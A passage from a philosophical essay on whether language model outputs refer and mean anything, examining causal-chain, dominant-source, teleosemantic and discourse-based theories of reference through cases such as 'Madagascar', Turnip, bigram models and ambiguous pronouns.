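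This does not yet defeat the externalist, since the people who wrote the training texts had intentions, and the idea of a chain is that later users benefit from what earlier ones did. But the comparison with Sita raises two other difficulties. First, she defers to one speaker, whereas a model's use of "bat" depends on a vast number of writers, some of whom meant the animal and some the equipment. Second, Sita is really deferring, because she would accept the first speaker's word about which bat it was. A model's output merely depends on what others wrote, as the parrot's depends on what others said. Calling this dependence a weak form of deference doesn't explain why it should have the same effect as Sita's.

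In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp distinguishes two views of how words get their meaning. On the subjectivist view, it comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, and on the consumerist view, it comes from the language the producer uses, whatever the producer thinks. Pepp argues that human language has both kinds of meaning, whereas a model's output has only the consumerist kind. People who call the output's meaning an illusion have assumed that only the subjectivist kind exists. This diagnosis is helpful, but it depends on the model using the language, which anyone who likens the model to a parrot denies.

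### Looking for the dominant source

Some causal theories don't give the reference-preserving intention this role. Gareth Evans thought that names can change their reference without anyone intending it. He held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it. Michael Devitt proposed something similar about the thoughts that lead a speaker to use a name. On these theories, the descriptions that speakers associate with a name matter because of their causal source, even if they are false. If most of what a village believes about a hermit is false gossip prompted by that hermit, the beliefs are still about the hermit.

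Evans and Devitt wrote about beliefs and thoughts, which Koch assumes models lack. Koch suggests replacing them with a model's statistical data about the words that surround a name. That data comes from texts people wrote, so on this proposal a name in the model's output refers to the dominant source of the information those people associated with it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already recommended this kind of revision. Their method, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to take a theory made for human speakers and remove whatever is peculiar to humans. They doubt that Kripke's theory fits AI systems as it stands, since such systems don't point at things and name them or form reference-preserving intentions. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants. It receives a mass of information about an applicant called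 Lucie and classifies her as high risk. Under their rule, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it receives in training. If that source is Lucie, the output is about Lucie, even if some of the information is wrong or came from somebody else.

Cappelen and Dever let dominance depend partly on the interests of the people who interpret the system, not just on the number of pieces of information. They recommend the interpretation that gives those people the most knowledge. Suppose a program assesses the American economy but comes to rely mainly on data from California. Whether "The outlook is good" is about the country or the state could then depend on what its users want to know. This may suit a program with one owner and one purpose, but it is awkward for a chatbot, because two readers with different interests could be entitled to different views about what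 the same sentence refers to.

The name "Muhammad" poses a more direct problem. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has learned in connection with the name, the rule implies that a message about another Muhammad's credit score refers to the boxer. Contextual vectors help, since a model can represent the name differently in different contexts, but they don't fix the rule as Cappelen and Dever state it. The customer may not appear in the training data at all, and so can't be the dominant source of anything the model learned from it. Even Lucie's case seems to need a wider rule, because the bank receives her details when she applies, after SmartCredit has been trained on other people's cases.

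The obvious fix is to count information from the conversation as well as from training. The customer's records are then the dominant source of the message's content, so the name refers to the customer. Koch's remark about names borrowed from users also supports this result, because the bank's message connects the model to a chain of use that leads to this Muhammad rather than to the boxer.

However, the two approaches can give different results. Luke's only substantial information about "Peano" is that its bearer proved a certain theorem, and that information arguably comes from what Gödel did. If so, the dominant-source rule may imply that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel, the result Mandelkern and Linzen used his case to refute. This conflict will seldom matter for a model that has learned from thousands of texts about Peano, but it could when the corpus mentions an obscure person only once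 and confuses them with somebody else.

### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

The main target of Ostertag's reply is "naive externalism", the view that a word's history alone makes it refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't fully commit to this view, but their quick argument that language models' words can refer depends on it.

The argument uses a theory of explanation on which every why-question contains a contrast, even if nobody states it. For example, paresis is a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If we ask why John has paresis when José and Maryan don't, "John had untreated syphilis and they did not" is a good answer, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a difference between them.

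The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O played a part in that history and XYZ did not. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so people have encountered oxygen wherever they have encountered water, and the chain of uses goes back to both.

Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, because they do not use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water and get something full of minerals. Even at work, a chemist who wants more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effects of isotopes will not. The externalist then has to explain how the rest of us defer to only the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without mentioning what speakers believe or intend.

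One could reject the theory of explanation, but Ostertag replies that "because the word traces back to H₂O" explains little, since the word also traces back to oxygen. This seems right. The point also holds for names, since people who encountered Peano also encountered his head, and the name "Peano" therefore traces back to both.

What follows for language models is less clear. The usual remedy is to say more about the naming. People introduced "water" for a kind of liquid, and the oxygen in a water molecule isn't the liquid in the sample. Paradigm terms work this way on Nimtz's account, so what they refer to depends partly on how the namers and their successors sort things. But they have already done this sorting, so Luke doesn't have to repeat it when he borrows a word, and as far as this argument goes, neither does a model. The problem about oxygen therefore shows that bare causal history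 isn't enough to fix reference for either people or models.

Ostertag agrees that models could in principle refer if they can have referential intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other people's usage, but questions whether either condition holds. Koch's argument from design tries to satisfy the second condition, so they disagree about whether a speaker's intention creates the link in the chain of use or only protects it.

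### The objection that only people refer

A more radical objection is that words have no relation to things for a model to inherit. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy take the internalist view that words work as instructions to systems in the mind. Following a remark by P. F. Strawson, they say that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail look exactly the same to a reader. The difference is that the reader suspects somebody meant something by the message.

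Part of their case is that externalist reasoning has limited scope. They grant that it applies to some words, such as names, but ask what "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to, and what place "here" refers to when a chatbot outputs it. This is a fair limit on the causal argument. Koch's extension to social kinds may cover "democracy", but no chain of use connects "not" or "every" to a thing that someone once named, so a linguistic account must explain the meaning of such words another way.

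They also argue that some sentences cannot be described in terms of things and events. If John and James are hunting each other, we can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they conclude that the words are about our ways of thinking. An externalist can reply that there were two chases, one by each man.

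Another of their examples seems to support the view they oppose. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences, and they think it obvious that we could learn nothing about reference from its output, however fluent. An externalist can agree, because the ants' patterns, unlike the texts in an ordinary corpus, have no history that leads back to Peano.

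Their deeper claim is that even if outside facts determine what a name refers to, a speaker's state of mind determines which facts are relevant. If this must be true of whoever produces each use of a name, a model without the right states of mind cannot inherit reference. But the claim is more plausible about a language than about each use of it. English speakers treat "Peano" as a name whose reference depends on its history, and that may settle how the name works for everyone who uses it, including people who have never thought about how it refers.

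Baggio and Murphy want to keep judging chatbots for accuracy. They don't want the falsity of "Peano taught in Bologna" to depend entirely on how readers happen to interpret it, so they propose that a chatbot's text can be about electrons even though neither the chatbot nor its words refer to them. They add that human language has a term, "electron", that picks out electrons. For someone who wants to know whether the text is true, this concedes most of what the externalist wanted. Baggio and Murphy still need to explain how the term picks out electrons and why a machine's use of it has the same subject.

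Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that chains of use link a model's outputs to objects, but thinks they don't explain how the inherited reference guides what the model does. Rhee proposes that a name has a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, social uses and habits of correction. Training turns traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations inside the model, which allow it to treat Paris in France differently from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls the result a derivative form of reference and doesn't claim that models refer as people do.

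This is a good account of how a model comes to use a name appropriately, but it can't replace the chain of use. Luke refers to Peano even though he has almost no profile for "Peano" and the little he has is wrong. A profile is more useful for working out which of several chains an occurrence of the name belongs to. If a chatbot recommends a hotel in "Paris" to somebody driving across Texas, the model's profile may explain why the name appeared there, but we need the name's history to explain how it can refer to a town in Texas.

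## Applying naming practices and the functions of words

A chain of earlier uses connects a chatbot's "Napoleon" with the emperor, but such a chain also connects a parrot's "Napoleon" with him. The chain alone therefore doesn't explain why the chatbot continues people's use of the name while the parrot continues only a sound. Grindrod looks for an explanation in two philosophical theories about human speakers. Gareth Evans's theory is about names and the information that circulates with them, and Ruth Millikan's is about why people keep copying linguistic forms. Grindrod applies both so that the case that models' output has meaning doesn't depend on accepting either one in particular. On both theories, anyone who uses a word relies on a language that already exists.

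### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

Evans's theory began as an objection to Kripke. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the large island off the coast, and other Europeans eventually did the same. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive change in the 16th century, long after Polo's death. Polo presumably intended to use the name as his informants did, and people who learned it from him intended to use it as he did. If such a chain of intentions fixed the reference, our "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, and everyone who calls Madagascar an island would be mistaken.

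The case led Evans to look instead to the main source of the information that speakers associate with a name. The University of Washington course handout *Evans* retells an example in which a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people wrongly take him for Turnip. The young people pick up the name from them, and the old people eventually die.

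According to Evans, whether the name now belongs to the youth or the hermit depends on what the old people passed on. If they told the young people little about the original youth, most of what the young people associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they passed on many stories about the youth, it may still be the youth's name, and the young people would accept that the man over the hill isn't Turnip.

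Michaelson (2022) and Sainsbury (2025) defend Kripke. Michaelson develops a version of the causal theory that can allow for a change of reference. In *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, Sainsbury denies that the reference changed. On Sainsbury's view, Polo tried to join his informants' practice but failed, and unwittingly started a new practice with a new name that sounds the same.

It matters little here whether an old name moved or a new one was created. Either way, Polo intended to use the name as others had and didn't, so this intention can't have determined what he was naming. But the case doesn't show that intentions are irrelevant, since Europeans who visited the island presumably also intended to talk about that particular island. *Madagascar revisited* explains how this case differs from Kripke's Gödel example by distinguishing attitudes to a particular thing from attitudes to whatever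 fits a description.

McKinsey (2011), in *Understanding proper names*, imagines that thirty years ago Fred met a woman called Helen and asked her on a date, but her twin sister Ellen secretly took her place. Fred married Ellen and has called her "Helen" ever since. His "Helen" surely refers to his wife, although the chain behind it leads to her sister. McKinsey concludes that chains are irrelevant to how we name people and things we know well. This conclusion doesn't apply to a chatbot that works only with text, since it doesn't know anyone in this way. But the example suggests that what a name stands for can depend on people who deal directly with its bearer.

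### Producers and consumers

Evans gave such people a central place in *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982. As McKinsey reports this later theory, an occurrence of a name refers to a thing when it is an instance of a practice in which the name refers to that thing. Producers can recognise the named thing, use the name when they deal with it directly, and add what they learn to the information that circulates with the name.

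Consumers have no such dealings and rely on what producers have found out. Aristotle's students were producers of his name, and everyone alive today is a consumer of it. Consumers are still full users of the name, and according to Evans, quoted by Sainsbury, a person can become one "just by hearing sentences in which the name is used". Some of the information in circulation may be false, but it is still about Aristotle if it comes from a practice that grew out of people's dealings with him.

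Grindrod argues that language models are consumers because training has given them the information that people attach to names. As evidence, a chatbot can answer a question about Aristotle's birthplace, rephrase the answer and expand on it. Grindrod also cites a standard task in which a system labels the names in a text. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", it should label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Researchers got promising results from early models such as BERT and GPT-2 without training them specifically for the task. This evidence is weaker, because a system could use the sentence to label Barbara as a person without having any information about her in particular.

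The probabilities of words can carry information about the things people write about, so it is no objection that a model stores only these probabilities. "Stagira", for example, is a probable continuation of "Aristotle was born in" because people who write about Aristotle believe that he was born there. Grindrod made the same general point against the argument from form.

Grindrod likes that this result is modest. Models use names meaningfully but depend on people who have more direct contact with the world, so the sceptic is right that models miss an important part of linguistic practice.

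### Evans's theory without the intention

Besides stored information, Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod acknowledges this requirement but removes it, so the theory applied to models is a revision of Evans's.

The revision is easier to make for Evans's approach than for Kripke's. According to *Notions of Nothing* (Friend, 2012), Kripke's speakers intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, while speakers on Evans's early theory intend to talk about whatever their stored information represents, and the main source of that information determines what it represents. If the information and its source already largely determine what a speaker refers to, the speaker's intention matters less.

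Grindrod says that Evans needed the intention mainly to select one practice when a form has several meanings, and suggests that later events in the conversation might do this instead. But the intention also seems to explain why a use belongs to any practice at all. A library catalogue holds much information under "Aristotle", but nobody would call it a consumer of the name. The defender therefore needs a further condition, most naturally that the stored information guides the production of new sentences containing the name. A language model meets this condition, while the catalogue and the parrot don't. Someone who still requires an intention then has to explain what it would add when a name has only one bearer.

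McKinsey would answer that a state of mind determines the reference, and that social practice is irrelevant. On this view, a speaker who knows almost nothing about Gödel refers to him by having in mind something like "the man named 'Gödel' whom I have heard others mention". McKinsey points out that this gives the same results as a chain of use for people who rely on others, so examples about such people can't show which view is right. The two views could give different results for a language model, which might be at the end of a chain without having any such thought. But whether its "Gödel" would then refer is the point in dispute, so this example can't show which view is right either.

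Grindrod's own views about mental content raise a more awkward problem. Grindrod denies that pretraining gives a model inner states about the world, but also says that the model has stored the information attached to "Aristotle". These claims conflict if storing information means having something like beliefs about Aristotle, but not if the model carries information about him only in the way that smoke carries information about fire. This weak notion of information may be all that the theory requires of a consumer, because the producers' dealings with Aristotle have already determined whom the practice is about.

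Evans's own theory allows for a user of this sort, because it separates referring from thinking. Evans held that to think about an object, a person must be able to distinguish it from all others. Someone who has merely picked up a name may be able to refer to its bearer without being able to think about him.

Sainsbury finds this position unacceptable. Students who hear in a lecture that David Hume was an eighteenth-century philosopher can then use his name, and nobody could sort their essays into those that express thoughts about Hume and those that merely refer to him. This seems right about the students, but Sainsbury's reason is that they use the name intentionally, and intending something with respect to Hume is already a way of thinking about him. That reason doesn't apply to a system without intentions. Sainsbury also accepts that even a person who utters a foreign sentence on a bilingual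 friend's advice arguably says what the sentence means without being able to think it.

### Cameras, tools and influence

Grindrod describes models as "only ever consumers". This is true of a chatbot that handles only text, and usually true of one that can search the web, because a search mostly returns what other people have written. Systems with sensors are harder to classify. Suppose a system reads a gauge in a reservoir and reports that Lake Harrow has risen four centimetres overnight. Nobody had that information before, and Evans's consumers can't add new information to a practice, so the system is not a mere consumer. But it isn't clearly a producer either, because Evans's producers can recognise what they name. If an engineer attached the label "Lake Harrow" to the gauge's readings, the system would keep using the name even if someone moved the gauge to another lake.

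A household robot would come closer if it could recognize a dog called Rex by sight and used his name to tell the family that he was limping, because it would deal with Rex itself and use his name with others who deal with him. A camera alone would not be enough, just as adding images to a model does not by itself ground its inner states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of a complex system has content, since many systems now combine a language model with external memory and tools. A similar question is which part of a system is a producer. A robot as a whole may have dealings with Rex while the language model inside it receives only a written description from another component. The model would then be a consumer, even though the robot is a producer. The robot's "Rex" can still refer to the dog, because producers and consumers both use names to refer.

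A consumer's output can also change the language it depends on. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much text people now write with the help of language models, including at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and, by late that year, roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. It also cites a preprint reporting that words typical of these models have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT.

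Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that machine output changes a community's language only if people adopt it and keep using it. Frequency alone does not make a phrase a norm, and one mark of a norm is that people correct departures from it. But small effects can build up, and they tend to push the language in the same direction because many people rely on the same few models. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe this as a division of linguistic labour with a new, non-human participant. They take no position on whether the model's output has content.

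Grindrod accepts that consumers can influence a naming practice. An ancient historian who never met Aristotle could have changed the information attached to his name by spreading a falsehood about him. But whether someone is a producer depends on where their information comes from, so influence alone doesn't make a language model a producer.

A language model's error could lead to a change of reference. Suppose two minor painters had similar names, models confused them, and people copied the mistake until nearly all the information circulating under the first painter's name came from the second painter's life. The first painter's name would then refer to the second, by the rule Evans applied to Turnip. A machine's error would have started the change, much as Polo's error did for "Madagascar", and people would have completed it by adopting the mistake.

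### Words that survive because they work

Millikan's theory covers words and grammatical forms of every kind, whereas Evans's later theory is about names. Millikan's is a teleosemantic theory, like the one that explained the frog's snap at flies, but it concerns the functions of linguistic forms rather than those of inner states.

As Grindrod presents the theory, each linguistic form has a lineage, a history in which people reproduce it partly because earlier occurrences served some purpose. The form is conventional because a different one could have served that purpose equally well. Unlike Lewis's account of convention, the theory doesn't require common knowledge.

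Millikan calls the effect that keeps a form in use its stabilizing function. A form stays in use because hearers respond to it often enough in a way that benefits both them and speakers. People would stop shouting "Fire!" if nobody ever left the building, and hearers would stop leaving if they never found a fire.

A linguistic form can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. Millikan holds that the indicative mood, the grammatical form of ordinary statements, has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. A statement that nobody believes still has this function, because the function comes from the form's history. A false sentence from a chatbot could likewise have an ordinary meaning but fail to perform its function.

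Like the frog's inner states, a form has meaning only if it has a function and performs it by means of a mapping onto the world. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location, so the dance is correct only if there is nectar there. The sentence "Dogs bark" also performs its function by mapping onto a possible state of affairs, and it is true only if dogs do bark. Millikan extends the theory to commands, whose function is to get hearers to comply.

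On this theory, a word's meaning on an occasion comes from its lineage, not from what Grindrod calls its "mental luggage". To show that a model's words have meaning, Grindrod therefore has to show that they continue the lineages of the words people use. A training corpus records people using forms for their purposes. By learning where each form occurs, a model becomes sensitive to the conditions in which people found it useful, which affects its output. Grindrod concludes that a word's function helps to explain why a model reproduces it, though it doesn't explain the ant's track.

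The theory also has a plausible implication for a case that Grindrod used to argue against mental content, in which a model learns to predict text in an artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model could be as fluent as real language models, but if nobody had ever used the words to inform or direct anyone, its output would inherit no stabilizing functions and so would have no meaning.

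### Testing the claim on two words

Grindrod contrasts language models with a bigram model, which selects each word based only on the one before it. According to Grindrod, a word's function helps explain a language model's output but not a bigram model's, because the bigram model's analysis of the corpus is too shallow to capture why people used the word.

We can test this with a corpus of five sentences: "Dogs bark" three times, "Dogs sleep" once and "The cat sleeps" once. The bigram model estimates probabilities by counting pairs of words:

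P(bark | dogs) = count of "dogs bark" ÷ count of "dogs" = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

Given "dogs", the bigram model writes "bark" with probability 0.75 because people wrote "dogs bark" three times in the corpus. They wrote it because those words are good for telling readers that dogs bark. If English speakers had used "quack" for the noise that dogs make, the corpus would contain "dogs quack", and the model would write that instead. The function of "bark" therefore helps to explain the bigram model's output too, so Grindrod's claim is too strong.

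The bigram model chooses each word using only the word before it, so it can't copy patterns that depend on earlier words. If we give it "The dogs near the cat", it writes "sleeps", because only "sleeps" follows "cat" in the corpus. An English speaker would write a plural verb, such as "sleep" or "bark", to agree with "dogs". Agreement across a distance helps readers work out which animals the sentence is about, but this function can't explain any of the model's outputs.

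We should therefore ask separately about each linguistic form whether its function helps to explain a system's output. The function of "bark" after "dogs" helps to explain even the bigram model's output, but the function of agreement across several words helps to explain only the output of models that use more of the text. If we built a series of models that used the last two words, the last five, the last fifty and so on, later models could copy forms that earlier ones couldn't. Functions wouldn't suddenly start to matter at any point in the series, so the difference between Grindrod's two systems is one of degree, though an enormous one.

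Grindrod could argue that language models differ in kind from bigram models because a language model has inner states that reflect the factors behind people's use of a word, while a bigram model has only a table of counts. This difference is real, but the argument would reintroduce a condition on a user's inner states, and part of the appeal of Millikan's theory was that it moved away from such conditions.

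If the difference is one of degree, we have to accept that a bigram model can produce the English sentence "Dogs bark", and that the sentence is true. We can accept this without saying that the model understands or asserts anything. Most of its longer output would be fragments that don't form statements.

The parrot is a harder case because the function of the name "Napoleon" helps explain its noise too. People say "Napoleon" because the name serves a purpose, and the parrot makes its noise because people said "Napoleon". If that were enough for meaning, the parrot's noise would be meaningful. A defender can avoid this result by requiring a system's choice of words to vary with the context roughly as the functions of the words do. The parrot doesn't meet this requirement if it says "Napoleon" whatever the topic. A bigram model meets it within a range of one word, and a language model meets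 it over long stretches of text. The requirement separates chatbots from parrots, but not sharply, because systems can meet it to different degrees.

A further difficulty is that a model does not help to maintain the functions of words during pretraining. It copies forms that speakers and hearers have kept in use. Human speakers drop a form when hearers stop responding to it, but no reader responds to a model's output at this stage. Training on human ratings changes this somewhat, because responses that raters find useless become less probable.

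Grindrod acknowledges that the functions of words explain a model's output in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past uses, and says that models meet the condition for meaning in a "non-human way". Millikan's theory, as Grindrod presents it, bases meaning on a form's history of reproduction. The difference between models and people would be a serious problem if using a word also required helping to keep it in use, but people can copy a word without noticeably doing so.

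### A function that comes from designers

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler uses Millikan differently in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. Wheeler denies that chains of use connect a model's names with their bearers. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books could ignore the fact that Kant and A. J. Ayer expressed propositions in them. Wheeler thinks that the posts in a training corpus similarly serve only as data about sequences of words. In his view, the output can still be true or false because the system's designers gave it the function of producing true sentences relevant to users' queries.

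The comparison with counting is weak because the frequency of "and" reveals very little about what writers were using their words to do, whereas a model's statistics depend on this in great detail. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, but in one of the quoted replies ChatGPT attributes those descriptions to public documents, not to any access to its inner states. Even an accurate description of the mechanism wouldn't settle whether it can continue a chain of use.

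Wheeler's examples of designed functions are more persuasive. A thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", and a printer shows that its cartridge is getting low. Neither device has intentions, but people designed them to state truths, and they do when they work properly. In another example, Wheeler shares an email account with a son who has the same first name. When a bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

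Stone and Stojnić can accept these examples, since they discuss form letters in which "you" refers to customers the designers never met. But the thermostat's engineers decided how its number would depend on the temperature, and Stone and Stojnić object that nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot. When ChatGPT outputs "those pieces" in a conversation about a user's essays, no designer has decided that it needs to refer to the essays or that it should use those words to do so.

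This objection doesn't defeat Wheeler, because a designed function can be general, just as an intention to produce English can. But to aim at true English sentences, the designers have to rely on the truth conditions those sentences already have in English. Their purpose can explain why a false answer counts as a malfunction, but not why "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is about Madrid.

Wheeler partly concedes this, holding that an accidental duplicate of a language model, never trained on texts that people wrote intentionally, would not produce truths. So the human history of the words matters on this account too, although Wheeler denies that this history gives the model a place in human chains of communication.

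The two ways of applying Millikan give different results for a base model. Developers train a base model to predict text whether or not the text is true, so it is doubtful that its function is to produce truths. If meaning depended on that function, the sentence "Birmingham is in England" might be meaningless when a base model produces it, but would be true when a chatbot does. If meaning comes from the lineages of the words, the sentence means the same in both cases. Lineages also give a better account of a chatbot built to deceive people. Its designed function would be to produce falsehoods, but its sentences would have the same meanings as those of an honest chatbot.

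## Settling what an ambiguous or context-dependent word means

The history of a word can explain what it stands for in English, but people can use the same English sentence to say different things. "She is happy" is about a cat if the speaker is pointing at a cat, and about a child if the speaker is watching the child open her birthday presents. If only a speaker's intention can settle what a sentence is used to say on a particular occasion, a chatbot's sentences could be neither true nor false even if its words had the history that gives them their English meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use cases like this as their first evidence that output without communicative intentions is meaningless.

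### Sentences that seem to need an intention

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that an animal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her sentence is true as her hearers understood it. They conclude that her intention helps to determine what "bat" means, even when the surroundings favour the other meaning. They add that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be very strange for her to say the sentence.

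The words in "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can be grouped in two ways, though none of them is ambiguous. If "with the briefcase" goes with "hit", Frank used the briefcase as a weapon. If it goes with "the boy", the boy was holding it. Here too, what Sita said seems to depend on which meaning she intended.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", "he" most naturally refers to David, but a speaker could use it for another man in the room. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that some pronouns would still be ambiguous even if a chatbot, which can't see or point at anyone, could use them only for people the text has mentioned. Their example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. The most natural reading is that Maya was wearing her own. But if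 we know that Sita has very poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see distant things, we can easily take the second sentence to be about Sita.

In the last case, Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, and says "Malik is quite tall". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the average height of boys his age as 102 to 109 cm. Her sentence is true if she is comparing him with those boys and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think many other kinds of expression similarly depend on the speaker's intention, including words like "every", "must" and "tasty".

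Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a language model outputs a sentence containing an ambiguous or context-dependent word, no intention selects a reading. There is therefore no fact about which reading is correct, and the output expresses no proposition. They apply this even to a seemingly clear exchange in which a user asks "Are there any mammals that can fly?" and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Readers assume that "bat" means the animal because that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach them something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning," which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the sentence. On their view, someone who took the word to mean sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood anything.

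### What follows if nothing selects a reading

A sentence can be meaningful without having a single correct reading. Sita herself may not have decided whether she was comparing Malik with boys his age or with all five-year-olds, but he is tall by either standard, so her sentence is true. Similarly, if neither Sita nor Maya was wearing red glasses, the sentence about them is false on every reading. This point helps less with "bat", because the two readings share little beyond the claim that something is stuck in the window.

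Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot outputs "Malik is quite tall", the question supplies the comparison. But then the question about flying mammals should be able to supply a meaning for "bat" in the same way. They could answer that a prompt can do this only because the user who wrote it had intentions. Meaning would then still depend on somebody's intentions, but much of what chatbots output could have a determinate meaning, because people write the prompts for most of it.

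Another possible answer for "bat" is that English has two words with this spelling, and the one that occurs is the one the speaker or model selected. This explains the judgment about Sita's mistake just as well, since she selected the word for the animal. The briefcase sentence needs a similar account of how its words are grouped. Grindrod cites research showing that the vectors of the early model BERT carry information about which words form phrases. A model could therefore represent one grouping rather than the other, though the research doesn't show that a chatbot does so whenever it generates an ambiguous sentence.

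### Letting the discourse choose the referent

Stone and Stojnić argue that a speaker's intentions don't determine what a pronoun refers to, even when the speaker is a person. They developed this view with the philosopher Ernie Lepore in *Discourse and logical form* (2017), which compares "he" with "I". Convention makes "I" refer to whoever is speaking, and on their view convention ties "he" to a feature of the context just as firmly.

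Stone and Stojnić model the context as a running record that includes a list of candidate referents ranked by prominence. Linguistic rules move candidates up and down the list as the discourse unfolds. A pronoun refers to the highest-ranked candidate that fits its grammar, so "she" refers to the highest-ranked female individual.

Some of the rules depend on coherence relations, which are the ways in which one part of a discourse connects with another. In "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there", the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach" instead, readers look for an explanation and are puzzled when they can't find one. Stone and Stojnić treat these relations as part of the structure of the discourse, and their main example shows how a relation can affect a pronoun. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings:

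- Under the relation they call Result, Liz poked someone because of the tickling. The pronoun then refers to the subject of the first clause, so Liz poked Phil.
- Under Parallel, the sentence compares two similar actions. The pronoun is the object of its own clause and refers to the object of the first clause, so Liz poked Stanley.

Someone who thinks intentions determine reference can explain this easily. A speaker describing Liz's revenge will have Phil in mind, and a speaker listing what people did to Stanley will have Stanley in mind. On this explanation, the coherence relation is only a clue to what the speaker intends.

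Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find this sentence defective, as if the speaker had mistakenly called Reagan "her". The rule for Parallel predicts this, because "her" is an object and the object of the first clause is Reagan. If Parallel were only a clue, hearers should be able to disregard it and take "her" to mean Thatcher, since she is a woman, the speaker has just mentioned her, and the sentence would make good sense that way. But people hear a mistake even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher.

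This is good evidence that hearers can't always reach the sensible reading by working out what the speaker meant, but weaker evidence that intentions play no part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conventions limit what a speaker can intend to express, as with "boot" in Toronto, and they could treat the rule for Parallel as another such limit.

Other critics doubt that grammar settles as much as Stojnić claims. Kaufmann, in *From Coherence Relations to the Grammar of Pronouns and Tense*, re-examines her English and Serbian examples alongside data from German and Japanese, and finds no compelling evidence for her position. Pagin, in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, gives a smaller role to convention in both prominence and coherence, and a larger one to finding the interpretation that best satisfies several constraints together.

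Even if the rules are right, something still has to determine whether the sentence about Phil and Stanley has the structure of Result or of Parallel. Kaufmann observes that grammar reduces the number of possible referents but still leaves a choice between pairings of a coherence relation with a referent. Stone and Stojnić could treat this like the choice between the two words spelled "racket" and say that it depends on which structure the speaker or model produced. They cite evidence that language models distinguish word senses internally, but they don't offer similar evidence for coherence relations.

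Nowak and Michaelson (2019) also object, in *Discourse and method*, that the theory still relies implicitly on the non-linguistic context. Someone watching a girl open her presents can say "She is happy" when nobody has mentioned the girl, so something other than earlier words must have made her prominent. This is a serious problem for a theory of human conversation, but it matters less for a chatbot that works only with text, because nearly everything that could make a candidate prominent is already in the conversation.

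### Letting later events decide

So far we have looked for facts at the time of use or earlier that settle a word's meaning. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, thinks that later events can also help settle what a use of a name means, and calls this view futurism. Other events can also have features that depend on what happens afterwards. For example, Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first instance of scat singing partly because they influenced later jazz.

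Michaelson illustrates this with a simplified history of "Madagascar". Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias comes across the island and calls it "Madagascar", because his map shows an island with that name in roughly the same place. Dias thinks he is using the name as others do, although it still refers to part of the mainland. This starts a new naming practice, and is not just a mistake, because people go on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions concerning the island. Michaelson's preferred version allows Dias's first use to belong to both the old practice and the new one. We can then say what that use referred to only relative to one practice or the other.

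Michaelson defends futurism only for names, as a way to distinguish unintentional namings from mistakes, and allows that intentions may matter elsewhere. Grindrod suggests that later discourse could also settle which meaning an ambiguous expression has. On this view, if a chatbot follows the sentence about Phil and Stanley with "Phil yelped and promised to stop", then "him" referred to Phil.

When a person writes those two sentences, we would normally say the second reveals what the first already meant. But if nothing in a model favoured Phil, there was nothing to reveal, and the futurist has to say that the second sentence made "him" refer to Phil. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so on this view the same first sentence could be about Phil in one run and Stanley in another. A futurist can accept this, since Armstrong's singing may also have caught on partly by luck.

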